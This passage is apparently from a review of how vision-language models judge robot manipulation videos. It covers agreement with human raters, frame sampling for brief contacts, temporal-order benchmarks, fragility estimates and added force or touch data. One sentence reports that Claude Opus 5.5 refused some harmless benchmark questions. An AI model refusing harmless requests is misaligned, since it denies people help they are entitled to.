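Combining models helped very little. Five of the leading models all got the same 63 severe-harm clips wrong, and a vote among them was less accurate than Claude alone on completion, harm and retries. The vote did better only at judging whether a robot that had failed could still recover, where it raised balanced accuracy from 65% to 73%. The three models with the largest errors also overestimated quality by more than a point on average, so a developer who used one of them to evaluate a robot policy would tend to overrate it.

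Some of the disagreement may come from the reference labels, since people reviewed only about half of GPT-6.1 Sol's drafts. Reviewers changed the drafted harm severity in 18% of the flagged episodes. If the 1,145 unreviewed episodes need changes as often as the reviewed ones did, about 115 of them have at least one questionable label. That is too few to explain most of the models' errors, although the reviewers could see the drafts and may have accepted some of their mistakes.

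### Whether people agree with the score

Navasardyan and colleagues checked the score against the choices of the two annotators who had judged 200 pairs of videos, neither of whom had helped set its weights. The annotators agreed with the score 80% of the time on average, not far below the 88% of the time they agreed with each other. Part of the gap comes from the events they overlooked, and part from speed, which they mentioned as a reason for their choices but which the score ignores unless the slower robot also needed more retries.

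The team also compared the score with judgments from RoboArena, where evaluators compare pairs of policies on real robots without knowing which is which. When one policy succeeded and the other failed, the score agreed with the evaluators 91% of the time. Agreement was much lower when both succeeded. Among pairs that evaluators considered equally good, the score gave a tie only 35% of the time, because it deducted points for retries and minor harm that the evaluators disregarded. A simpler score based only on progress gave a tie in 83% of these pairs.

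The deductions did help when the evaluators preferred one of two successful attempts despite giving both the same progress score. Agreement with those preferences rose from 20% to 70%. So retries and harm explain many of the preferences people express, but people often don't mind a bump or a second try. A developer whose customers feel the same way should probably reduce the deductions for minor faults.

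The reviewer who ranked attempts at three tasks seems to have penalized retries more than harm. Among the successes, the number of retries alone had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the reviewer's ranking, compared with 0.50 for the full score and 0.27 for harm. ROBOMETER and RoboReward-8B, the specialist judges from the previous section, reached only 0.22. They reached 0.73 and 0.41 when failures were included, so much of their apparent skill seems to come from telling successes from failures. These figures come from one person's ranking of a few dozen videos.

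### Choosing better demonstrations

A quality score can help choose which recordings a robot should learn from. Navasardyan and colleagues tried this with 1,926 simulated attempts to put an object in a basket. They disturbed the robot, for example by opening its gripper too early, so that many of the successes would be messy. They then trained new policies on a random selection of attempts, on successes alone, or on the highest-scoring attempts. At each training-set size, they used the same number of frames for every selection method.

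With about 12,000 frames, the policy that learned from the highest-scoring attempts caused harm in 31.9% of tests, compared with 40.1% for the policy that learned from successes alone. It also succeeded more often (95.9% versus 91.4%). With four times as much data, the difference in harm shrank to two percentage points, and random selection did about as well as either method. So careful selection seems worthwhile mainly when recordings are scarce.

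The scores in this experiment came from contact forces and object positions in the simulator, not from a VLM, so the result shows what accurate scores can do. Less accurate scores might still be useful. In the training sets selected for success alone, about 42% of the attempts were clean. If a VLM accepted 93% of the clean attempts and half of the messy ones, the clean share would rise to about 57%, compared with roughly 70% in the sets the team chose with simulator scores. Whether that increase would produce a gentler robot is unknown.

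### Training a grader

A VLM can also learn to grade from human examples. *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 13,000 recordings of real robots. Ten experts scored each of about 6,000 of them from 1 to 10. The experts agreed closely, and one expert's scores typically had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the average of the others. Whether the robot had succeeded had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts' average, so their scores reflected success but also much else.

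The team tested small open VLMs with up to about four billion parameters. Without training, InternVL3.5-4B's grades had almost no correlation with the expert scores (0.01). After training, the correlation rose to 0.80. The team's own grader, AutoEval-S, reached 0.81. It packs four neighbouring frames into each image, which captures short movements without giving the model more images to process.

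These correlations cover successes and failures together. Failures make up 37% of the recordings and tend to get low scores, so a grader can raise its correlation considerably just by recognising them. AutoEval-S may also rely on signs of human control, since it learned to tell with 99% accuracy whether a person or a policy was controlling the robot. If the human operators worked more smoothly, the model could give their recordings good grades without closely assessing how well the task was done. Its correlation with the experts fell to 0.71 on a sample of 50 recordings with unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar arms.

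Liu and colleagues then used AutoEval-S to compare five policies. RDT succeeded in 56% of its attempts and ACT in 40%, but ACT got the higher average grade, 3.7 compared with 2.4. Human graders produced a similar reversal in the simulated tasks, but this result is weaker evidence because the model gave the grades, and errors in its grading could have caused the reversal.

Training also helped models judge very small visual differences. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two still frames was closer to completing the task. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time on simulated kitchen tasks and 55.4% on real recordings, where guessing would give 50%. A small Qwen model trained on both successful and failed attempts by the same robots reached 93.6% and 90.0%. A version trained only on successes did much worse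 at telling a good attempt from a failing one.

The task is harder than grading a whole video because two frames convey little about movement, but it suggests why an untrained model might overlook a slightly crooked grip. Sudhakar and colleagues point out that a one-millimetre misalignment can make the attempt fail.

### Comparing two attempts

A judge may find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to decide whether one deserves a "medium" rating. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), from a different team than TouchSafeBench, uses this idea. Its VLM first describes each video, covering smoothness, pauses, progress and visible contact. It then compares the two descriptions and picks a winner without knowing which policy produced which video.

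Many such comparisons produce a ranking of the policies. The team uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength and assumes that

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

If policy A wins three quarters of its comparisons with policy B, its strength is three times B's. Random errors in single comparisons tend to average out, but a consistent bias in the model towards, say, the faster robot will not.

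The team reports that the rankings agree with human preferences. But the method doesn't allow ties, while RoboArena's evaluators often considered two successes equally good. A fault that the model leaves out of its description also can't affect the comparison, and *VISOR* found that models tend to overlook brief faults. The videos come from a simulator set up to match the real robot, so the method relies on each policy being as clumsy in the simulator as it is on the robot.

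### What needs no VLM

A robot's own records can measure several parts of quality more precisely than any video judge. Smoothness is the clearest case. Engineers often measure it by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Four successive positions are enough for an estimate:

jerk ∝ p(t) − 3p(t−1) + 3p(t−2) − p(t−3)

For a robot that moves at a steady speed through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives 3 − 6 + 3 − 0 = 0. If the robot stalls at 1 and then jumps to 3, its positions are 0, 1, 1 and 3, and the result is 3 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 3.

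Robots commonly record their positions a hundred or more times per second. A VLM that receives one frame per second cannot measure a tremor, and better prompts would not help, because the movement happens between frames. Following a vibration that repeats five times per second requires more than ten frames per second, and the highest fixed rate in the RoboGrade tests was four.

Valle and colleagues compared measures of this kind with their engineers' grades. They recommend one based on sudden changes in the velocity of the robot's gripper. Its correlation with poor grades was between 0.56 and 0.70 for picking up objects, depending on the policy. The correlation was lower for moving one object near another, from 0.07 to 0.42, partly because the measure doesn't account for how the object ended up.

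Some failing robots got excellent smoothness scores because they never located the object and stood still. Requiring a minimum amount of movement would exclude those cases.

*JitterVLA* (Ogunwoye, Seyidov and colleagues, October 2026) shows that smoothness has a drawback. A policy typically sends the robot a new target only a few times per second, at irregular intervals. The robot's controller can jump to each new target or move gradually between them. The paper reports on about 70,000 simulated replays in which different controllers received identical targets and delays.

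The table shows results for hand movements recorded from 20 people, with an average delay of 0.2 seconds. The jerk value is the level that the motion exceeded only 1% of the time. Tracking error is the typical distance from where the hand should have been.

| Controller | Jerk (m/s³) | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to each target | 615 | 9.9 cm |
| Moves gradually between targets | 106 | 11.9 cm |
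| Strictly limits jerk | 23.5 | 14.8 cm |

A grader that looked only at smoothness would choose the last controller, which strays furthest from the intended path. That deviation might be fine for handing someone a towel but not for putting a plug in a socket.

Motion records also have limits. When Ogunwoye and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real robot arm, they could not tell the first two controllers apart from the position record. In a later session, an accelerometer on the arm measured 3% to 14% less jerk with gradual movement in all six pairs of runs. They did not measure comfort or safety, so it is unclear whether a person next to the arm would notice the difference.

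The same records give the duration of an attempt, the length of the path and the number of times the gripper closed, which is a rough count of repeated grasps. A force sensor measures how hard the robot pressed. None of this shows whether a cup tipped over, a package came open or the robot picked up the wrong can. Those judgments need a camera, and a VLM is a reasonable tool for them.

*Eval-Actions* compares the two kinds of evidence most directly. Liu and colleagues built a quality score from completion, smoothness, time and visible collisions, and adjusted its weights to match expert rankings. On new recordings, the score's correlation with the experts' scores was 0.90, almost as high as another expert's. The formula needs no VLM, but a person or a system still has to detect the collisions and decide whether the task succeeded.

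The team then trained AutoEval-S to predict this score from different inputs. It reached a correlation of 0.54 using only a three-number summary of the robot's speed and acceleration, 0.81 using only video, and 0.84 using both. A fuller motion record might help more than this summary did.

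## Tests of single abilities: brief contact, fragility and the order of events

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best judge in the RoboGrade tests, but it found only about half of the harmful events. Some of the others may have happened between the frames it received. The model may also have received frames showing an event but overlooked it, confused the order of events or failed to realise that the action would do damage. Extra frames help when an event fell between frames, but not when a model cannot tell touching from nearly touching. Researchers have separately tested how well models detect contact, follow the order of events and predict damage, mostly on footage without robots.

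### The odds of catching a brief contact

In the RoboGrade tests, Claude received 32 frames per camera. Over a 20-second clip, that is one frame every 0.625 seconds. If a contact is visible for 0.1 seconds and is equally likely to happen at any moment, the probability that a frame shows it is

P = contact time / gap between frames = 0.1 / 0.625 = 16%.

In a two-minute clip, the same 32 frames are 3.75 seconds apart, and P falls below 3%. The table compares sampling rates for the 20-second clip and estimates token use from Gemini's standard 258 tokens per frame.

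| Sampling | Frames | Gap | Chance of catching the contact | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 20 | 1 s | 10% | 5,160 |
| 32 per clip | 32 | 0.625 s | 16% | 8,256 |
| 2 per second | 40 | 0.5 s | 20% | 10,320 |
| 4 per second | 80 | 0.25 s | 40% | 20,640 |
| 10 per second | 200 | 0.1 s | 100% | 51,600 |

One frame may not be enough to judge a brief contact. A picture of a gripper against a dish rack doesn't show whether the gripper hit the rack or came to rest there. Capturing three frames during the contact requires sampling at 30 frames per second, which uses about 155,000 tokens for twenty seconds of video.

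These odds matter most for events that leave no trace. If the bump does shift the rack, every later frame shows the rack in its new place, and a model can infer that something hit it.

In three evaluations, raising the frame rate stopped helping at about five frames per second. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 questions about brief events, such as an object falling. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% correctly at one frame per second and 38.3% at five, but gained nothing more at eight or sixteen. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that older open models did best at about five frames per second and clearly worse at 15 to 25, which it attributes to redundant frames overwhelming the model's context window. The hazard monitor HD-Guard also gained nothing measurable beyond five frames per second.

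At five frames per second, a judge would still miss half of all contacts that last 0.1 seconds. A laboratory could instead use the robot's sensors to find suspicious moments and send the model closely spaced frames from those moments alone.

### Errors on events that the frames do show

Missing frames explain only some of the errors in Moment-Video. For 300 questions, two people checked whether the frames sampled at eight per second contained enough evidence for an answer. They judged that 278 to 291 of the questions could be answered from the frames, depending on the model. The open models included in this check still answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly.

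The best of the 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6% on the whole benchmark, while people scored 84.3% on a sample of the questions. On clips from industrial settings, people scored 92.5%, Seed-2.0-Pro 41.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2% and GPT-5.4 5.0%. A model answers each multiple-choice question several times with the options reshuffled (four times for four options) and gets credit only if it is right every time. Gemini and GPT-5.4 also received only one frame per second, so better sampling would probably narrow the gap.

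Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, tested contact more directly. They animated a ball bouncing off walls in 24-second clips and asked Gemini 3.6 Flash to count the wall contacts. The clips had between 0 and 12 contacts, at rates from one every two seconds to four per second.

| Frames supplied | Correct counts |
|---|---|
| About 1 per second | 19.6% |
| 4 per second | 29.3% |
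| Three frames around each contact | 68.6% |

The 68.6% is a best case, because the number of frame groups can reveal the answer. The model was almost always right for clips with up to five contacts, but even with this help it was almost never right for clips with ten or more. So when a clip had few contacts, most of the difficulty was in finding them. This is encouraging for robot footage, where a clip seldom contains ten collisions, if something else can direct the model to the right moment.

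The model did better on changes that stayed visible. It counted correctly in 37.1% of clips in which a display switched from one state to another, but in only 6.4% of clips in which a shape blinked. The two kinds of clip also look different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how long the change lasts. Still, it suggests that a toppled cup is easier to detect than a bump that leaves everything in place.

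Asking the model to reason step by step left its accuracy on the ball at 19.5%. With this prompt, the model reported more than twice as many contacts as there were, which would cause many false alarms if it were used to judge robots.

The reported times were even less reliable than the counts. At four frames per second, the model's contact times had an F1 of only 3.7% against the true times, down from 36.6% on ordinary video. Most correct counts at that rate came with a wrong list of contacts. The model may have been unable to track time when it received separate frames. Printing the time on every frame, as HomeSafe-Bench did, might help. Whatever the cause, a correct number of retries or collisions is weak evidence that a judge detected them.

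### Telling before from after

The order of events can determine whether a robot did something wrong. If the robot opens its gripper before the glass reaches the rack, it has dropped the glass instead of placing it, but the final frame may look the same either way.

Many video tests don't measure whether a model can follow the order of events, because one frame is enough to answer many of their questions. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and 60 of them can be answered from the last frame. A model that cannot follow the order of events would get those 60 right, guess about half of the other 40 correctly and score about 80%. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) uses two popular benchmarks, MVBench and Video-MME, as controls because they are not very sensitive to temporal information.

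*Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) is designed to prevent this shortcut. It has 500 pairs of short clips, with captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the man eats then watches TV" and "the man watches TV then eats". The model has to choose the right caption for each clip, and it scores only if it gets both clips in a pair right. Guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o scored 54.0%, or 59.2% when told to reason step by step, and people scored 93.4%. With only one frame, GPT-4o fell to 28.2%.

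Some Vinoground pairs show different people or places, which may let a model tell the clips apart without following the action. *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026) therefore excludes such pairs, which three annotators identified by inspecting all 500.

Another way to make a matched pair is to play a clip backwards. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) uses 1,300 forward and reversed pairs of actions such as pouring, assembling and opening. A reversed clip of a door opening looks like a door closing, but water flowing up into a jug looks impossible, so a model could recognise the reversed clip by its strangeness. Zhang and colleagues avoided reversed clips for that reason.

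*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of clips that show nearly identical people, objects and backgrounds and differ only in how something happens. For example, a man might open a door gently in one clip and forcefully in the other. Each pair comes with two questions whose answers swap between the clips, and a model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both clips. Random guessing would earn credit on 6.25% of pairs.

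People got 98.2% of the 600 items right, Gemini 3 Pro 48.2% and GPT-5 46.3%. GPT-5 answered 77.3% of the individual questions correctly, but that figure greatly overstates its grasp of the pairs. Its score on the items fell to 4.5% when the team gave it one random frame, and to 3.0% when they put the frames in random order. These results are good evidence that the test measures what it is meant to.

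The table shows the kinds of difference that bear most on robots. The number of items follows from the published percentages.

| What differs between the clips | Items | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, such as opening or closing | 88 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Order and overlap of events | 108 | 49.1% | 69.4% |
| Which event caused another | 40 | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| Direction of movement | 70 | 40.0% | 24.3% |
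| Number of repetitions | 36 | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| Speed | 28 | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Gentle or forceful | 18 | 16.7% | 50.0% |

Both models got fewer than a third of the repetition items right, which is consistent with the trouble RoboGrade's judges had counting retries. The force scores amount to 3 and 9 correct items out of 18, so they are weak evidence of which model is better. *ORDO* (2026) reports that the 600 items use only 280 distinct pairs of videos. A model that misreads one pair may get several items wrong, so the effective sample is smaller than 600.

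Sampling at five frames per second raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 56.2% and GPT-5's to 51.0%, but at ten frames per second both fell back to about 50%. GPT-4o similarly scored lower on Vinoground with 64 frames than with 32. A reasoning mode added 3.3 points to GPT-5's score on TimeBlind, but that is about six of the roughly 180 items in the comparison.

Training may help more. *ORDO* trained small open models on questions whose answers depend on the order of the frames. On Vinoground, Qwen3.5-9B then scored about nine points higher than a control version trained with shuffling. When the test frames were shuffled, all the models scored close to chance, so the improvement came from using the frames' order.

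GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are several versions behind the current models. There seem to be no published scores for GPT-6 or Gemini 4 on these paired tests, so it is unknown how far current models still trail people.

### Failing to see or failing to reason

Much newer results exist for text and still images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' 5,552 wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

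More than half of the questions include an image, but none include video, and this is not a robot test. The 73% partly reflects how the questions were selected, because the team kept only those that at least one model had failed. A language model assigned the causes, although a second language model chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. Under their main measure, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers all four versions correctly on four separate tries. The table gives the results for Gemini 4 Carbon.

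| Questions | Low effort | High effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% | 42.4 points |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% | 3.1 points |

If a model misreads the picture, further reasoning will mostly build on wrong facts. GPT-5.5's errors on the THÖR-MAGNI recordings of a real robot came mainly from misjudging distances. A laboratory that pays for longer reasoning should therefore check whether it improves the verdicts.

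Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same model cannot correct its answers to questions it gets wrong every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, such questions accounted for about half of the shortfall on the strict measure.

Perception is improving, however. On the strict vision measure, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest judge on RoboGrade, scored 51.5%, partly because it refused some harmless questions. GPT-6.2 Astra might therefore judge robot video better, but good results on still images don't guarantee that.

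*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives a more even split. It sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models into failures of perception (53%), of inferring what the picture implies but doesn't show (41%) and of abstract reasoning (5%). One of the eleven causes it lists is treating an overlap in the picture as an overlap in space. A FailBench judge made that mistake when it concluded that an open gripper in front of some grapes was holding them.

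The difference between 73% and 53% is unsurprising because the two tests use different questions and classify errors differently. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason, so a panel of such judges would often agree on the wrong answer.

### Knowing what would break

Judging whether a robot handled an object too roughly also requires knowing how easily the object breaks. An egg, for example, breaks more easily than a tin.

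Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour, in *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, tested this kind of knowledge with 100 generated images, each showing something moving towards a robot just before a collision. The images fall into eight categories: soft objects, mushrooms, plants, water, dust, animals, bulky objects and sharp objects. GPT-5.2, GLM-4.6V, Qwen3-VL-235B and Llama 4 Maverick rated the risk of damage to the robot, and separately to the object, from 0 to 10.

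The ratings mostly followed common sense. All four models rated soft objects, mushrooms and plants least dangerous to the robot, and bulky and sharp objects most dangerous. They gave plants, mushrooms and animals high ratings for the damage they could suffer. Mushrooms scored low on the first scale and high on the second, so the models distinguished harm to the robot from harm caused by it.

The four models disagreed most about the risk to the robot when it faced water or dust, which is reasonable because a picture may not show whether a robot is waterproof. They also disagreed about damage to bulky and sharp objects. GLM-4.6V rated the risk to bulky objects as low, unlike the other three. Kiemel and colleagues agree with GLM-4.6V because the category includes wrenches and stones. Ratings within the soft category also varied widely, but much of that variation may be correct because the category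 contains both plush toys and balloons.

The team did not test the objects in collisions with a robot or collect expert ratings, so the study has no reference labels from which to calculate an error rate. The team called the numbers "plausible" based on its own judgment.

The images also leave out speed. Doubling the speed of a wrench quadruples its kinetic energy, but a still picture of the wrench looks the same. Kiemel and colleagues suggest scaling the rating by speed where it is known, but did not test this. None of the eight categories is devoted to glassware, eggs or ripe fruit, the things a household robot is most likely to break.

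### Seeing that the grip was too hard

A model can correctly label eggs as fragile and still rate a grip that cracks one as acceptable, because judging the grip requires detecting the effect of the force in the video.

Some physical properties do show in video. A ball's bounciness, for example, follows from two heights:

bounciness = √(rebound height / drop height).

A ball that falls one metre and rebounds to 64 centimetres has a coefficient of restitution, a measure of elasticity, of 0.8, and how fast a sliding object slows down reveals the friction. *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (2025) provides real and synthetic clips with measured values for friction, elasticity and viscosity, and prompts video models to estimate them. Estimating these values well would require tracking motion accurately, which the paired tests suggest is difficult for general-purpose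 models. Tristram and colleagues, who tested whether video models encode force, cite an earlier benchmark, Physion++, in which models did not reliably infer hidden mechanical properties from videos of objects interacting.

Grip force is harder to see, because a gripper that squeezes an object from both sides may not move it at all. What remains visible is how far the object gives way:

deformation = force / stiffness.

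Suppose a gripper presses with ten newtons. A sponge with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre compresses by one centimetre, which a camera can easily record. A drinking glass with a stiffness of a million newtons per metre compresses by a hundredth of a millimetre. Until the glass breaks, the video looks the same at one newton as at ten. A better prompt or a higher frame rate would not help much, because the picture hardly changes.

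*PhysVista* (2026) includes a test of whether models recognise that visual evidence alone cannot determine the value of properties such as friction. A judge that recognised this would sometimes answer "can't tell".

Training data may make the problem worse. *TaF-VLA* (2026) notes that standard robot datasets describe tasks with phrases such as "pick up the cup" and leave out instructions about force, such as "grasp tightly". The paper is about models that control robots, but a judge trained on the same recordings would have few examples of what a tight grip looks like.

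No published benchmark appears to test mishandling directly, by showing a model the same robot gripping the same egg, peach or paper cup at several measured forces and asking which grip was too hard. TimeBlind's 18 items on gentle and forceful actions are similar, but nobody measured the forces. RoboGrade's harm labels cover only harm visible in the recording, so a peach that looks fine at the end of the clip but turns brown the next day would count as unharmed.

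### Adding touch, force and sound

When a video lacks the evidence needed for a judgment, another sensor, such as a touch sensor, may supply it. Most of the research on this is about using touch to control robots rather than to judge their actions.

The clearest numbers come from *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot in 20 trials of each of five tasks that depend on contact.

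| What the model received | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Touch data only | 16% |
| Camera images and touch images | 30% |
| Camera images and force described in text | 50% |
| Camera images, touch images and text | 48% |

Touch data more than doubled the success rate, and force readings written as text helped more than pictures from the touch sensor. Adding the pictures to the text used more tokens and didn't help further. A judge may benefit less than a model that controls a robot, which can also react to the readings and try again. Still, anyone who has force data could easily try adding a line to the judge's prompt, such as "peak grip force 14 newtons at 6.2 seconds".

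Force can also be drawn on the image itself. *VisForce* (Lee and Lim, 2026) drew the measured and desired forces onto the camera image at each fingertip of a robot hand. The hand grasped and lifted an egg in 70% of attempts and a toothpaste tube in 80%. The same drawing would show a judge both the force and where the hand applied it, but Lee and Lim used it only for control. Their recordings combine video with measured fingertip force, which a test of mishandling needs.

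If the force limit for an object is known, a simple program can check the reading against it without a VLM. The model's general knowledge is more useful for setting the limit. *Tactile-VLA* (2025) divides the work similarly. The robot judges beforehand whether an object is heavy or fragile, chooses a force to match, and then adjusts it by touch. The 0-to-10 ratings from Kiemel and colleagues don't show whether a VLM can name a safe limit in newtons.

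Touch can also confirm that an attempt failed. *CoTacWAM* (2026) uses a separate detector that checks for failure from touch and joint positions, and the robot's control program then corrects the grip. This seems sensible for slipped grasps, because a loss of fingertip pressure is direct evidence of a slip, and the FailBench judges mostly missed such slips on video.

Sound may also help detect brief contact. A glass that hits a rack makes a noise even if no frame shows the contact, and an ordinary microphone takes thousands of samples per second. *Audio-VLA* (2025) adds contact sounds to a robot's control program to overcome the limits of vision. A judge could use sound to find the moment of a possible impact and then examine the frames around it. It would have to distinguish the sound of the glass from the noise of the robot's motors, and it could not use sound to detect a gripper slowly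 crushing a soft fruit.

Much of the data for testing such judges already exists. Navasardyan and colleagues note that several FailBench collections include force or sound recordings, which they did not give to the models. Running the same judges on the same clips with and without those recordings would show how many wrong verdicts come from the limits of video.

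## Do the models agree with human raters?

No sensor records whether a robot was careless or left the table tidy, so researchers ask people and then report how often a VLM gives the same answer. That percentage can be high even when the model has learned little.

Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 clips safe and 10 unsafe. If both chose at random, they would both say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They would therefore agree on 82% of the clips by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

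kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters actually agree on 90 clips, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is low because the raters agree that 85 clips are safe and 5 are unsafe, but each rater also flags 5 clips that the other calls safe, which is half of the clips that rater flags. If each rater flagged only five clips and they had none in common, they would still agree on 90% of the clips, but kappa would fall slightly below zero.

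A model can agree with human raters well by one measure and badly by another, and which measure matters depends on how the model is used. Someone searching for accidents most needs the model to agree with people on individual clips. A developer choosing between two robots needs it to rank them as people would, and can tolerate errors on individual clips if they cancel out. A company that requires fewer than 5% of runs to be careless needs the model's absolute scores to match people's.

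*ManiTaskGen* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had VLMs control a simulated household robot through commands such as "pick" and "place". Some of the tasks, like making a desk cleaner, have no exact right answer, so human raters and a VLM each judged from before-and-after pictures whether the robot had succeeded.

| Model controlling the robot | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to the VLM judge |
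|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 40% |

The judge ranked the three models in the same order as people did and overestimated each success rate by only four or five points, but it disagreed with people on 22.7% of the attempts. The published figures are consistent with 68 disagreements in 300 attempts, about 41 where only the judge accepted the attempt and 27 where only people did. Most of these disagreements cancel out in the averages, which is why the success rates are close. The matching order is also weak evidence of agreement, because with 100 attempts per model, each success rate is uncertain by about plus or minus nine points.

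The team re-examined the disagreements and attributed 47% of them to VLM errors. In one case, the robot was supposed to move objects to the left side of a table but put them on the right, and the VLM accepted the result. The team considered the other disagreements ambiguous, which is to be expected when the task is to make something tidy.

### Judging a plan and judging the result

Dai and colleagues then ran two tests more carefully, with 100 cases each. In the first, the judges decided whether a proposed task was feasible, for example whether the table had enough free space. In the second, they decided whether an attempt had succeeded. Three people labelled every case, and three small commercial models voted. The last column of the table is estimated from the published counts.

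| Question | Kappa among people | VLM vote matched people | Kappa between the vote and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task feasible? | 0.90 | 92% | 0.83 |
| Did the robot succeed? | 0.85 | 85% | about 0.6 |

The drop from 92% to 85% understates how much worse the models did on the second question. People agreed with each other almost as well on that question as on the first, so ambiguity in the tasks can't explain most of the drop. Dai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that judging success is harder because the model has to compare two pictures in detail and interpret the goal.

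Gemini 3.5 Flash matched people on 84% of the attempts, GPT-5.6 Luna on 79% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 75%. The vote was only one percentage point better than Gemini alone, and each rejected ten attempts that people had accepted.

The vote wrongly accepted only five attempts, so it was stricter than people. The judge in the first comparison was more lenient than people, and most of the general models in FailBench seemed to be too. Whether a judge is stricter or more lenient than people evidently depends on the model and the tasks.

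The team kept human judgment as its main measure for open-ended tasks. For tasks with an exact goal, a program compares object positions without people or a VLM. None of this measures safety. For example, before-and-after pictures cannot show that the robot hit a lamp on the way unless the lamp fell over.

### Checking people against a physical record

People may be less reliable than the simulator at judging whether two things touched. *SafeStage* allows a comparison, using 97 simulated tasks in which a robot can reach its goal unsafely. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can that is propping up a bottle, and the bottle falls if the robot moves the can first. In another, an orange dropped onto a plate from too high may count as delivered and then roll away. Across four robot policies given ordinary instructions, about 71% of the successful attempts broke the task's safety condition.

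Automatic evaluators check these safety conditions using the simulator's data on positions, contacts, speeds and which object supports which. They don't use the video, so their accuracy isn't evidence of how well VLMs judge safety. To validate the evaluators, reviewers watched videos of 240 attempts and labelled each attempt safe or unsafe. The reviewers knew the safety condition but not the evaluator's verdict.

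Measured against the reviewers' labels, the evaluators had an F1 of 97.3%. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| When the hazard arises | Unsafe according to people | Of these, flagged by the evaluator | Safe according to people | Of these, flagged by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robot moves the target | 73 | 73 | 7 | 2 |
| During the movement | 55 | 54 | 25 | 3 |
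| After the task is complete | 34 | 33 | 46 | 2 |
| Total | 162 | 160 | 78 | 7 |

The F1 overstates agreement a little because most of the attempts were unsafe. A program that labeled every attempt unsafe would have an F1 of 81% overall and 95% in the first row. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still very high at about 0.91.

In seven of the nine disagreements, the evaluator reported a violation and the reviewers saw none. The evaluators count a contact when it lasts for several frames and its force exceeds 0.1 newtons, about the weight of a ten-gram object. *SafeStage* warns that people may find brief contacts and small violations of a safe distance hard to see on video, and it treats the reviewers' labels as a consistency check rather than the truth. The reviewers may have missed real violations in the seven cases, or the thresholds may be too sensitive, but nine disagreements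 are too few to tell which.

If human reviewers miss a light touch, a benchmark based on their labels will count a model's correct detection as a false alarm and mark a model that also misses the touch as correct. The TouchSafeBench expert struggled to see furniture contacts from the robot's and the person's cameras, and RoboGrade's two annotators overlooked some brief events even though they agreed with each other 88% of the time. Contact labels should therefore come from a simulator or sensor wherever possible.

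The 240 *SafeStage* videos would make a good test for VLM judges because each has both a human label and a physical label from a simulator. If a judge's answers matched the human labels but not the simulator's, the video probably would not show enough evidence to determine the physical label. A judge that matched neither would probably be misjudging the video itself.

### Impossible robots and dangerous robots

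A video from a world model has no physical record to check, because no robot made the movement. The reference therefore has to come largely from people, and it matters whether they were asked about realism or safety. A realism score can't replace a safety score. A generated robot arm that stretches by half a metre to set a wine glass down gently is impossible but harmless, while an arm that slams the glass into the rack can be physically realistic.

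*RoboWorM* (Le Thien, Nguyen et al., 2026) had people rate only realism. Two raters watched 291 generated videos in short segments and rated each segment good, medium or bad, depending on whether the robot was deformed, blurred or moving impossibly. They were told to ignore other objects and whether the robot's grasp succeeded.

The raters gave the same rating to only 53.6% of the 8,093 segments. If both had used the three ratings equally often, they would have agreed on 33% by chance, which would make kappa about 0.30. In a second task, they judged whether two camera views of a robot showed the same scene, and agreed on 56.0% of 300 videos. An expert settled the disagreements in both tasks.

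The team compared the final ratings with those of four VLMs. The best of them, Gemma 4 31B, matched the final rating on 58.4% of the segments. This seems to put the model ahead of the people, who agreed with each other on only 53.6%, but the two figures are not comparable. When the raters agreed, both of them matched the final rating automatically. When they disagreed, the expert may have sided with one of them, so on average each rater would have matched half of the time:

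53.6% + 46.4% / 2 = 76.8%

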